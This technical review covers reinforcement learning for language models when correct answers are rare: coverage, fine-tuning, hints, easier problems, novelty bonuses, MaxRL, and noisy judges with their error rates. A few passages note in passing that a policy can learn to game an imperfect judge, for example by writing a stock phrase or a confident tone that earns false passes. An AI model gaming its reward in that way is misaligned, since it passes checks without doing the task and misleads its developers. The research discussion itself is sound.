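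Longer answers make the loss even less informative, because small errors in predicting each token add up. Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee from the KL divergence, the part of the loss that a perfect model would not have. For a shortfall of ε, the guarantee requires about e^(KL/ε) samples, which is nearly 500 million for a divergence of 2 and a shortfall of 0.1. Doubling the divergence squares the number. In their graph-reasoning experiments, the divergence grew in proportion to answer length but coverage did not, and sampling several answers still worked. They prove that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss.

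In one run, the divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one for drawing many samples.

Nobody can compute the coverage profile exactly, since it depends on the unknown distribution the data came from. The theorem concerns picking the best of N samples, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the link to GRPO is less well understood. In practice, a developer can sample the starting model many times on each training prompt and count the correct answers with a trusted checker.

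### Preparing the model with supervised fine-tuning

If the pass rates are too low, the standard remedy is to train the model on some correct answers first, using supervised fine-tuning.

In the toy policy with two answers, imitating the good answer changes the parameter θ at a rate of 1 − p, which is close to its maximum of 1 when p is tiny. Raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes 7.9 units of time, compared with 1,013 for plain policy gradient. Starting from 0.0001, it takes 10.2 units instead of 10,017. Clay and colleagues relied on the same effect when they used fine-tuning to raise the starting rate of a film quotation.

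A short supervised phase is often enough, since the aim is only to make passing answers common enough to sample. Longer imitation moves more probability towards the methods and style of the examples and away from other correct methods. It also teaches the model any bad habits in the data. The code model that Aphale and Liu trained had gone through a long supervised phase before its pass@10 fell sharply during reinforcement learning.

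*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers indirect evidence about whether a supervised phase removes methods from the model. Reinforcement learning straight from a pre-training checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's hypothesis is that after supervised training on the same questions, reinforcement learning has little left to do except refine solutions the model has already seen. That hypothesis is about how much remains to be discovered, so it is not a direct measure of how many methods the supervised phase removed.

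Whether a supervised phase before reinforcement learning is worthwhile depends on the model. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. They ran 48 configurations, with and without a supervised phase, and tested them on 105 descriptions. The supervised phase was essential for Llama 3.1 8B. It was largely redundant for Qwen 2.5 14B, whose diagrams matched the descriptions less well after reinforcement learning if the model had first gone through the supervised phase.

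Coverage could explain this difference. An output that doesn't parse as a diagram gets no quality score, so a model that rarely writes valid diagrams has little to learn from. But the two models differ in size as well as family, and the reward was a graded score built from 38 measures rather than pass or fail. The experiment supports checking what a model can already do before fine-tuning it, but it doesn't establish a rule for sparse rewards.

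### The best judge depends on the policy

Whether a starting model gets a useful signal depends on the judge as well as on coverage, because the judge's scores have to vary enough across the answers that the model writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* distinguishes this variation from accuracy, which it defines as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A reward model that scores every good answer 0.501 and every bad one 0.500 has perfect accuracy but almost no variance in its rewards.

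The paper proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. It also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow in cases where training with a very inaccurate one is fast. Training with the inaccurate model is fast if the model scores one sufficiently good answer well above all others and the starting policy gives that answer some probability.

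To test this, the experiments used a strong reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human preferences. One teacher ranked answers exactly as that model did, but its scores were closer together, giving it 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. Another teacher, trained on the policy's own answers, ranked only 66% of pairs of those answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The 100%-accurate teacher improved a 2.8-billion-parameter model much more slowly than the less accurate teachers did.

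After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which was the deliberately squeezed teacher, so the negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general pattern. The advantage of an inaccurate teacher was also temporary, since with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

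Because reward variance depends on which answers the policy generates, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. The paper proves this and also finds that, among public reward models, the best choice varied between starting models.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can enlarge small differences between graded scores, along with any noise in them. A binary judge can't give scores that are close but different, but it can still give all of a policy's answers the same score, which leaves no difference to enlarge. Suppose the true reward is for a correct final answer. A strict judge passes only solutions with that answer, while a lenient judge passes any solution that uses the right method. A weak policy uses the right method 20% of the time and gets the right answer 0.1% of the time. For a strong policy, the figures are 99% and 50%.

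| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge: pass rate | 20% | 99% |
| Lenient judge: mixed groups of eight | 83% | 7.7% |
| Strict judge: pass rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Strict judge: mixed groups of eight | 0.8% | 99.2% |

The weak policy would learn more from the lenient judge than from the strict one, even though the strict judge makes no errors, as long as practising the method leads to more correct answers. If the lenient judge gave its extra passes for something useless, such as a confident tone, the reward variance would be just as high, but the policy would learn the wrong thing.

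### Can training go beyond the starting model?

If reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers the model samples, it may never teach the model to solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after training on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

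In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. On the 2024 AIME, a starting model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting models were just guessing. Of 25 hard school-mathematics problems that one of them had solved at least once, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

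Changing the training method made little difference. Six algorithms performed similarly, and using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of eight helped only slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. Distillation (supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked answers) raised the whole pass@k curve above the starting model's. This would be expected if the limit comes from the model having to sample an answer before training can reinforce it.

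That limit explains why training might add nothing, but not why pass@256 would fall. In Mroueh's idealised analysis, the pass rate rises on every prompt where it isn't zero, so pass@k should rise too. But real training uses small groups and a single set of parameters for all prompts. A problem the policy solves once in 200 attempts rarely produces a signal of its own, while updates from easier problems keep changing the policy. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a related explanation, that a limited number of samples can commit the policy to the wrong approach to a prompt. It concludes that without outside help with exploration, training can only exploit, preserve or lose what the starting model has.

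*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and calls the answer decisive. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem.

By contrast, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolved, so the gains did not show in the total. Some of these changes would happen by chance. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.2% has a 60% chance of 256 straight failures, and then a 40% chance of at least one success in the next 256 attempts. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which restricting updates to problems with no successes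 in eight rollouts raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks.

The gains in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* are also evidence against a fixed limit, but they extend only to k = 32, and many of Yue and colleagues' crossovers occurred at larger k. A prior supervised phase cannot fully explain the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues' main mathematics runs also started directly from pre-trained models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the starting model if the problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), regards the dispute as unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely near the edge of what a model can already do.

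Some of the disagreement comes from treating 256 failures as proof that a model can't solve a problem. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would succeed given an astronomically large number of attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts on average will usually fail all 256, but training on related problems could raise its pass rate until successes start to appear in the sampled groups. That would count as a new ability under pass@256, even though the starting model could already solve the problem very rarely.

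All of these comparisons need a reliable checker. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect answers, a model that never solves a problem still has a 92% chance of getting at least one pass in 256 attempts. A developer who measures coverage with the same judge that sets the reward could therefore conclude that a model is ready for training when it produces no correct answers to reinforce.

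## What can be done when correct answers are too rare to sample?

A developer whose model almost never answers correctly can sample more answers, fine-tune the model on correct solutions first, add easier problems, give hints, or change how training calculates and weighs rewards. Each of these has helped in some experiments, but most still require the model to succeed occasionally. The experiments used automatic checkers with known answers, so they show how well each method helps a model find correct answers but provide little evidence about what happens when a learned judge makes mistakes.

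Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, point out that some problems look too hard only because a length limit cuts off the model's answers before they reach the result. They found that training on these problems is often easy, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning. A checker that rejects correct answers can also make the pass rate look like zero on problems the model can solve.

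### Sampling more answers per problem

The simplest remedy is to use larger groups, but even a large group may contain no correct answers. When Qu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a common training set, it solved fewer than half of the problems.

In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 16 and 64 rollouts per problem. They trained the same Qwen3 model with DAPO on OmniMath, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on two years of the AIME and on BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems. They also tried two kinds of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. ReFT uses correct solutions that the model wrote unaided, and ReGFT adds correct solutions that it wrote with help from a human-written solution. The scores are percentages.

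| Fine-tuning first | Rollouts per problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | none | 59.2 | 46.7 | 30.5 |
| None | 16 | 63.2 | 54.3 | 36.1 |
| None | 64 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| ReFT | 16 | 66.2 | 57.8 | 35.0 |
| ReFT | 64 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| ReGFT | 16 | 67.0 | 56.7 | 37.4 |
| ReGFT | 64 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

Increasing the rollouts per problem from 16 to 64 raised every score by 2.1 to 6.2 points. Both settings produced 8,192 answers per step (512 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 128 problems with 64), so the gain must come from concentrating the answers on fewer problems or from the way DAPO filters them.

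DAPO replaces groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. A problem with a 1% pass rate therefore stays in the batch 15% of the time with 16 rollouts and 47% with 64, while a problem with a 50% pass rate nearly always stays at either size. Larger groups thus shift the training batch towards hard problems. This would explain the gain, but because of the replacements, the two settings may also have generated different total numbers of answers.

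Unlike Yue and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k across a wide range of k, up to 1,024 samples per problem. They attribute the difference to their starting model and larger number of rollouts. But more rollouts aren't enough for every problem. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, a group of 64 rollouts has only a 0.06% chance of containing a correct answer.

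### Fine-tuning on human solutions

Many hard problems come with human-written solutions, but training a model to imitate them can make it worse. On a set of hard problems, Qu and colleagues measured a pass rate of 2.0% with fine-tuning on full human solutions and 13.6% with reinforcement learning alone. Long fine-tuning made the model memorise the solutions, so its outputs varied too little for it to explore. Stopping early left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

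The human solutions are short and skip much of the reasoning, while the model usually has to reason at length to reach an answer. ReGFT tries to get around this mismatch by showing the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution, then having it solve the problem from the beginning in its own words. The hidden 20% usually contains the answer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned only on problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 16 attempts.

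With 64 attempts per problem, the hint modestly raised the share of OmniMath problems the model solved, from 68.6% to 70.8%. The model solved 5.9% of the problems only with the hint and 3.6% only without it. Another 64 unaided attempts would have solved some problems that the first 64 missed, so the hint probably accounts for less than 5.9%. About a quarter of the problems remained unsolved either way. Wu and colleagues partly blame the checker, which couldn't reliably mark proof-style answers.

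After reinforcement learning with 64 rollouts, the ReGFT model scored 2.9, 1.1 and 0.5 points higher on the three tests than the model with no fine-tuning. Each AIME has 30 problems, so 1.1 points is about a third of a problem. With 16 rollouts, the gains were 3.8, 2.4 and 1.3 points. Fine-tuning helped more with fewer rollouts, but increasing the rollouts from 16 to 64 raised scores more than fine-tuning did on two of the tests and by about the same amount on the third.

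### Adding easier problems

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, chose a task on which their starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, never succeeded. The prompt describes a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a named node at the end of one branch. The task needs no outside knowledge, and changing the number or length of the branches changes its difficulty.

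The success rate stayed at zero with all four methods tried. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, failed as expected because all five rollouts in every group failed.

VinePPO samples several continuations from just before and just after a step, then credits the step with the change in their success rate. None of the continuations reached the right answer, so every change was zero. Clay and colleagues avoided this on an AIME problem by giving partial credit for intermediate results, which a judge could recognise even when the final answer was wrong.

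The third method, progress rewards, uses a different model, called a prover, to write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half or more of the steps received some credit, but the policy still learned nothing useful and often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too unlike the policy. A step that lets a capable prover finish may not help a policy that can't continue from it.

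The fourth method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for succeeding at least once in N attempts, to encourage more varied answers. When nearly every attempt fails, the method pushes the model very strongly away from its failed answers. On smaller graphs, this also made the model output repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented this collapse but produced no successes.

All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time, so their failures on the large graphs are less likely to be due to faulty implementation.

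The model did learn the hard task, still using Dr. GRPO and the same pass-or-fail reward, when half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes. One of the provers helps explain why, because it trained only on these easier graphs and solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. It had learned a search procedure that also worked on larger graphs. Once a policy sometimes succeeds on the hard graphs, training can reinforce those successes directly.

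On some easy graphs, the model learned procedures that did not transfer to the hard ones. With two branches of five nodes, it learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections and never had to backtrack. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

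Mixing all three kinds of easy graph with the hard ones worked, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available difficulty level instead of guessing the right one. They suggest that the useful examples teach skills, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. This is a conjecture, but it fits the shortcuts the model learned in the failed runs.

### When easy problems hold back hard ones

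Qu and colleagues found that easy problems could also hinder learning on hard ones. They selected 256 hard mathematics problems that their Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and added easy problems that it solved about 30% of the time. Some runs also used hints taken from human solutions. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training problems | Hints | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
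|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | no | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| 256 hard | no | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard | yes | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | no | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | yes | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | no | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | yes | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

Without hints, adding 1,000 easy problems to the training mixture cut pass@1 on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving the model on problems where it already earns rewards. The model uses the same parameters for all problems, so updates from easy ones can make it less likely to explore useful approaches to hard ones. Adding the easy problems also reduced the hard problems' share of the rollouts to about one in five, which could account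 for part of the drop.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, describes a similar pattern within a single run. The share of problems that the model couldn't solve in 16 attempts fell at first and then rose. After step 150, the unsolved problems included some that the starting model could solve.

To isolate the effect, Qu and colleagues trained on just one hard problem and one easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one. The effect of a closely related easy problem is unclear. According to the main text, it made progress slightly faster than training on the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, many more steps were needed.

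These results do not necessarily contradict the graph experiment. A five-branch graph and a ten-branch graph need the same procedure, while two mathematics problems may have little in common. The starting success rates also differed. The graph model never succeeded, so easy examples couldn't make it worse. Qu and colleagues selected hard problems that the mathematics model had failed 128 times in a row, but when they measured it again, its pass rate on them was 0.57%. At that rate, up to about 4.5% of groups of eight would contain both correct and incorrect answers, enough for training on the hard problems alone to make progress.

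The two studies also measured different things. Prakash and Buvanesh tested the model on new graphs, while the hard-problem scores in the table come from problems in the training set. On the AIME, which was not in the training set, adding 1,000 easy problems raised pass@1 from 49.6% to 61.9%. A developer who wants a generally better model may still want the easy problems, but one who needs progress on a particular hard set has to track the model's score on that set separately.

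### Giving the model part of the solution

POPE, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, adds the opening of a human solution to the prompt. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one that let the starting model solve the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the prompts for hard problems included the opening and an instruction to continue from it, and the other half gave only the problem.

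The checker applied the same standard to both versions, and training never rewarded the model for reproducing the hint. The hint only made it easier to reach an answer that could pass. Training with hints raised pass@16 from 32.9% to 42.5% on hard problems tested without hints. It also prevented most of the damage from easy problems: in the largest mixture, pass@1 was 14.0% instead of 2.2%.

Qu and colleagues think practice with hints also helps on problems without hints because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps. While working from a hint, the model restates and reconsiders parts of it, so it also practises from points it could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on problems without them, as expected if their explanation is right.

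POPE needs written solutions and a model that follows instructions well enough to use them. Qu and colleagues also expect POPE to fail when the model lacks the knowledge to understand the hint.

Using the same openings for fine-tuning was much less effective. A model fine-tuned on human openings followed by its own correct continuations reached a pass@1 of only 5.1%. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning solved virtually no more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone. With the same starting model, ReGFT did slightly better than no fine-tuning. One difference is that ReGFT's training examples contain only the model's own writing, while the examples with human openings also teach the model to produce those openings.

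### Why extra randomness seldom helps

Another way to look for rare answers is to make the policy's choices more random, either by raising the sampling temperature or by adding a reward for entropy (a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). But the randomness affects every token, and errors add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining a 1,000-token solution, the finished solution is intact 37% of the time. If the chance is 1% per token, that falls to about 0.004%.

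Solving a hard problem may take only one or two unusual choices, such as trying induction instead of algebra, followed by hundreds of ordinary steps done correctly. Sampling with more randomness makes the unusual choices more likely, but it also causes more mistakes in the ordinary steps.

Qu and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus when training on their hard problems. The model's next-token choices became uncontrollably random early in training, and it solved about as many problems as it did without the bonus. They also loosened the clipping limit so that a rare success could change the policy more, but this too increased entropy without a meaningful gain. They argue that a single update on a rare success takes probability away from the model's usual tokens without teaching it to reproduce the whole successful answer.

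### Rewarding unfamiliar answers

Larger groups, easier problems and hints all help the policy find passing answers without changing what counts as a pass. A developer can also change the reward itself, for example by adding partial credit from a model or a bonus for novelty. In *Reward engineering*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses methods that replace a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient proxy defined by a machine learning system. A learned judge is already such a proxy for the true reward, and partial credit or a novelty bonus adds a second proxy.

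A misleading hint may waste rollouts, but the policy still has to give a passing answer to earn any reward. A bonus lets the policy earn reward without solving the problem, so the developer has to keep the bonus small or remove it later in training.

Tuyls and colleagues tested a bonus called RepExp, which rewards answers that differ from the rest of their group. To compare answers, it uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. RepExp averages the final layer's hidden states over an answer and compresses the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus is

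bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + the sum of hhᵀ over the group

Here, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that makes Σ invertible. Σ records which directions the group's vectors cover, so a vector in a rare direction gets a larger bonus. Suppose the group has eight vectors of length 1, with seven pointing the same way and the eighth at right angles to them. With λ close to zero, each of the seven gets a bonus of about 1/7, and the eighth gets about 1.

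The trainer multiplies the bonus by a weight β and adds it to the pass-or-fail reward. If all eight answers fail, their rewards differ only in the bonuses. Under the standard GRPO formula, the unusual answer then has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would have without the bonus. Making β smaller hardly changes this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks along with β. The policy therefore gets a training signal even when it never succeeds, but that signal pushes it towards any unusual answer.

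Tuyls and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the RepExp bonus. On the 2024 AIME, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. Across three mathematics tests, it needed between 3.2 and 13.4 times fewer attempts to match GRPO's result at 256. When the models were given many attempts per problem, GRPO did worse than the starting model, while RepExp matched or exceeded it. This is encouraging evidence that RepExp preserves variety, but the starting model could already solve many of the problems, so the results do not show that RepExp can start learning when no sampled answer is correct.

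The same measure of novelty can also be used to choose which answers to send to a checker. Tuyls and colleagues found that this helped strong models most, especially on hard questions, while some weak models gained nothing or did worse. It also didn't help with answers sampled at a high temperature, perhaps because incoherent text looks novel too. Both findings are a problem for sparse rewards, since the hidden states of a model that rarely succeeds may also be a poor guide to useful differences.

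### Giving rare successes more weight

Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning (MaxRL), introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026), keeps the pass-or-fail verdict but changes how much each problem counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, the pass rate on each problem, while MaxRL aims to maximise the average of log p. Raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as raising another from 10% to 100%. The resulting update weights each problem by 1/p, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains.

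In practice, the change takes one line of code. The trainer divides by the group's average reward instead of its standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group mean

Under MaxRL, a lone pass in a group of eight gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO, and each failure gets −1. The group's policy update is 2.65 times as large as the one GRPO would make from the same answers. With seven passes, it is only 0.38 times as large. MaxRL therefore puts more of the training signal into hard problems and less into nearly solved ones than GRPO does.

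MaxRL only approximates log p with a finite group, and larger groups bring it closer. If every answer in the group fails, the update is zero, as in GRPO. Tajwar and colleagues therefore gave their maze-solving model a short supervised phase so that it would start with some successes. They then trained it on a million different mazes, and MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze did better than GRPO with 128.

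They also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four test sets, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons. During training, MaxRL also found at least one correct answer to a larger share of the problems.

These results are hard to reconcile with another experiment by Qu and colleagues, who optimised pass@k directly on their hard problems and solved fewer of them as k increased. The two objectives are closely related, because the gradient of log p is a weighted sum of pass@k gradients. Qu and colleagues attribute their result partly to their pass@k method giving some reward to incorrect answers. This narrows the gap between a rare success and the failures around it, whereas MaxRL widens it.

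The wider gap makes MaxRL more dependent on an accurate checker. Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL needs up to about 20 times fewer samples than GRPO at test time, but this assumes a perfect verifier picks out the correct answers. During training with a learned judge, the only answer passed in a group of eight may be wrong, and MaxRL would give it an advantage of 7.

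## What do random judge errors do when correct answers are rare?

When correct answers are rare, even an accurate judge passes more wrong answers than correct ones. If the errors are random, the average training update still points in the right direction, but the noise around it grows quickly as the success rate falls.

Suppose a judge accepts 2% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, and let p now be the probability that a rollout is truly correct. If p is 0.2, 200 of every 1,000 rollouts are correct. The judge accepts 180 of these and 16 of the 800 wrong ones, so 92% of the rollouts it accepts are correct.

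| True success rate p | Correct answers passed, per 1,000 rollouts | Wrong answers passed, per 1,000 rollouts | Share of passes deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. Correct passes fall in proportion to the success rate p, while false passes level off at about 20 per 1,000 because nearly all the answers are already wrong. False passes outnumber correct ones when p is below about 2.2%.

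At p = 0.001, a group of eight rollouts has a 14.9% chance of containing a false pass and a 0.7% chance of containing a correct one, so a false pass is about twenty times as likely. About 15% of groups are mixed, compared with less than 1% under a perfect judge. A developer who watches only the share of mixed groups would greatly overestimate how much useful feedback the policy gets.

### Why the average update can still be right

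Assume that the judge's errors depend on nothing about an answer except whether it is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns the false-positive rate. The gap between the two is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often, and 0.88 in the example. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the same relation as

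average reward for an answer = false-positive rate + J × true reward

Averaging over everything the policy writes replaces the true reward with p:

average reward = false-positive rate + J × p

Under this assumption, training can change p but not the two error rates, so the gradient of the average reward is J times the gradient of p. On average, plain policy gradient therefore moves in the same direction as it would with a perfect judge, at 88% of the speed.

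Wrong answers receive 96% of the passes, but they also receive nearly all of the failures. At p = 0.001 the average reward is 0.021, so a pass scores +0.979 relative to the average and a failure scores −0.021. A wrong answer passes 2% of the time and fails 98% of the time, so it averages about −0.0009. A correct answer averages +0.879. False passes make individual wrong answers more likely, but the many small penalties make wrong answers in general less likely by a slightly larger amount.

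GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. At p = 0.001, false passes raise this standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.14. With unlimited sampling, that would cut the average update to 19% of what a perfect judge would give. With groups of eight, the average update stays at about 86%, close to J, because groups that small would benefit little from the lower standard deviation even with a perfect judge.

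The argument depends on the judge's errors being independent of the answer's content. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real judges often break this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a false pass more likely. The policy can then learn to write the phrase, and J no longer describes the effect of training.

### The noise around the average

A correct average helps only if training collects enough samples to get close to it. Suppose each correct pass moves the policy one unit in a shared direction, and each false pass moves it one unit in a direction unrelated to the others. Unrelated moves partly cancel, so n false passes move the policy only about √n units.

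At p = 0.001, the judge gives about 22 false passes for every correct one. After 22 correct passes and about 490 false ones, the useful movement and the random movement are equal, at about 22 units each. The useful movement becomes larger only after this point, which takes around 25,000 rollouts to reach, compared with about 240 at p = 0.01. A tenfold drop in the success rate makes this wait a hundred times longer, although the wait for the first correct pass grows only tenfold.

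This calculation is rough because wrong answers from one policy have a lot in common, so their effects aren't really independent. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the random part more formally by comparing it to genetic drift, the chance changes in how common a gene is in a small population. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many rollouts per prompt. Lowering the learning rate also shrinks them, but it slows the useful movement too.

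J leaves out much of this effect. When correct answers are rare, a judge that rejects many of them can train a model better than one that accepts many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real judges of mathematics. One accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.50. The other, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. If these rates held at p = 0.01, 2.5% of the answers the first judge accepted would be correct, compared with 23% of the second's. By the same rough calculation, the first judge would need about nine times as many rollouts before the useful movement exceeded the noise.

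Random movement may also damage abilities that the training never tests. When every answer in a group is wrong, a perfect judge leaves the policy unchanged, but a noisy one still changes parameters that the model uses for other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Cai and colleagues' runs with uncorrected noise, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Some of the noise in that work depended on the format of the answer, so purely random errors may not explain the whole drop.

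### Flipping rewards on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested how much J matters by flipping a trusted checker's verdicts at random with fixed probabilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
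|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory. The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero and lost nearly all of its ability when J was negative. The title's other claim, that noise affects the rate of learning but not its final result, remains untested. Every noisy run ended below the clean one, but Rad and colleagues say two passes through the data are too few to show the long-run outcome.

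The collapse at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly fast, given that training at J = 0.3 gained only two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically score zero. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

The two runs at J = 0.3 support the point about false positives. Rad and colleagues link the difference between the runs to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts faster progress for a judge without false negatives, the opposite of what happened. Their general equation fits better. In it, the average advantage gap between correct and wrong answers equals J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At the starting success rate, the gap is about 1.6 for the judge that makes only false negatives and 0.7 for the one that makes only false positives.

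In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training in mathematics tolerated much more error. They reversed the rewards for a random share of questions, so that every correct answer to those questions earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. Qwen-2.5-7B began at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. It peaked at 75.85% with no rewards reversed and at 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of questions. At 50%, where J is zero, it failed to learn.

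Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, when J was still 0.4, twice the value that Qwen tolerated. In theory, any positive J should only slow learning, so something about the model must matter as well. Lv and colleagues think that wrong answers from a strong model still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does less harm. They consider Llama's reasoning too weak for this to help.

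### Why the studies report such different losses

Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on whole questions because they expected errors on individual answers to do little beyond slowing convergence. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports the opposite on programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

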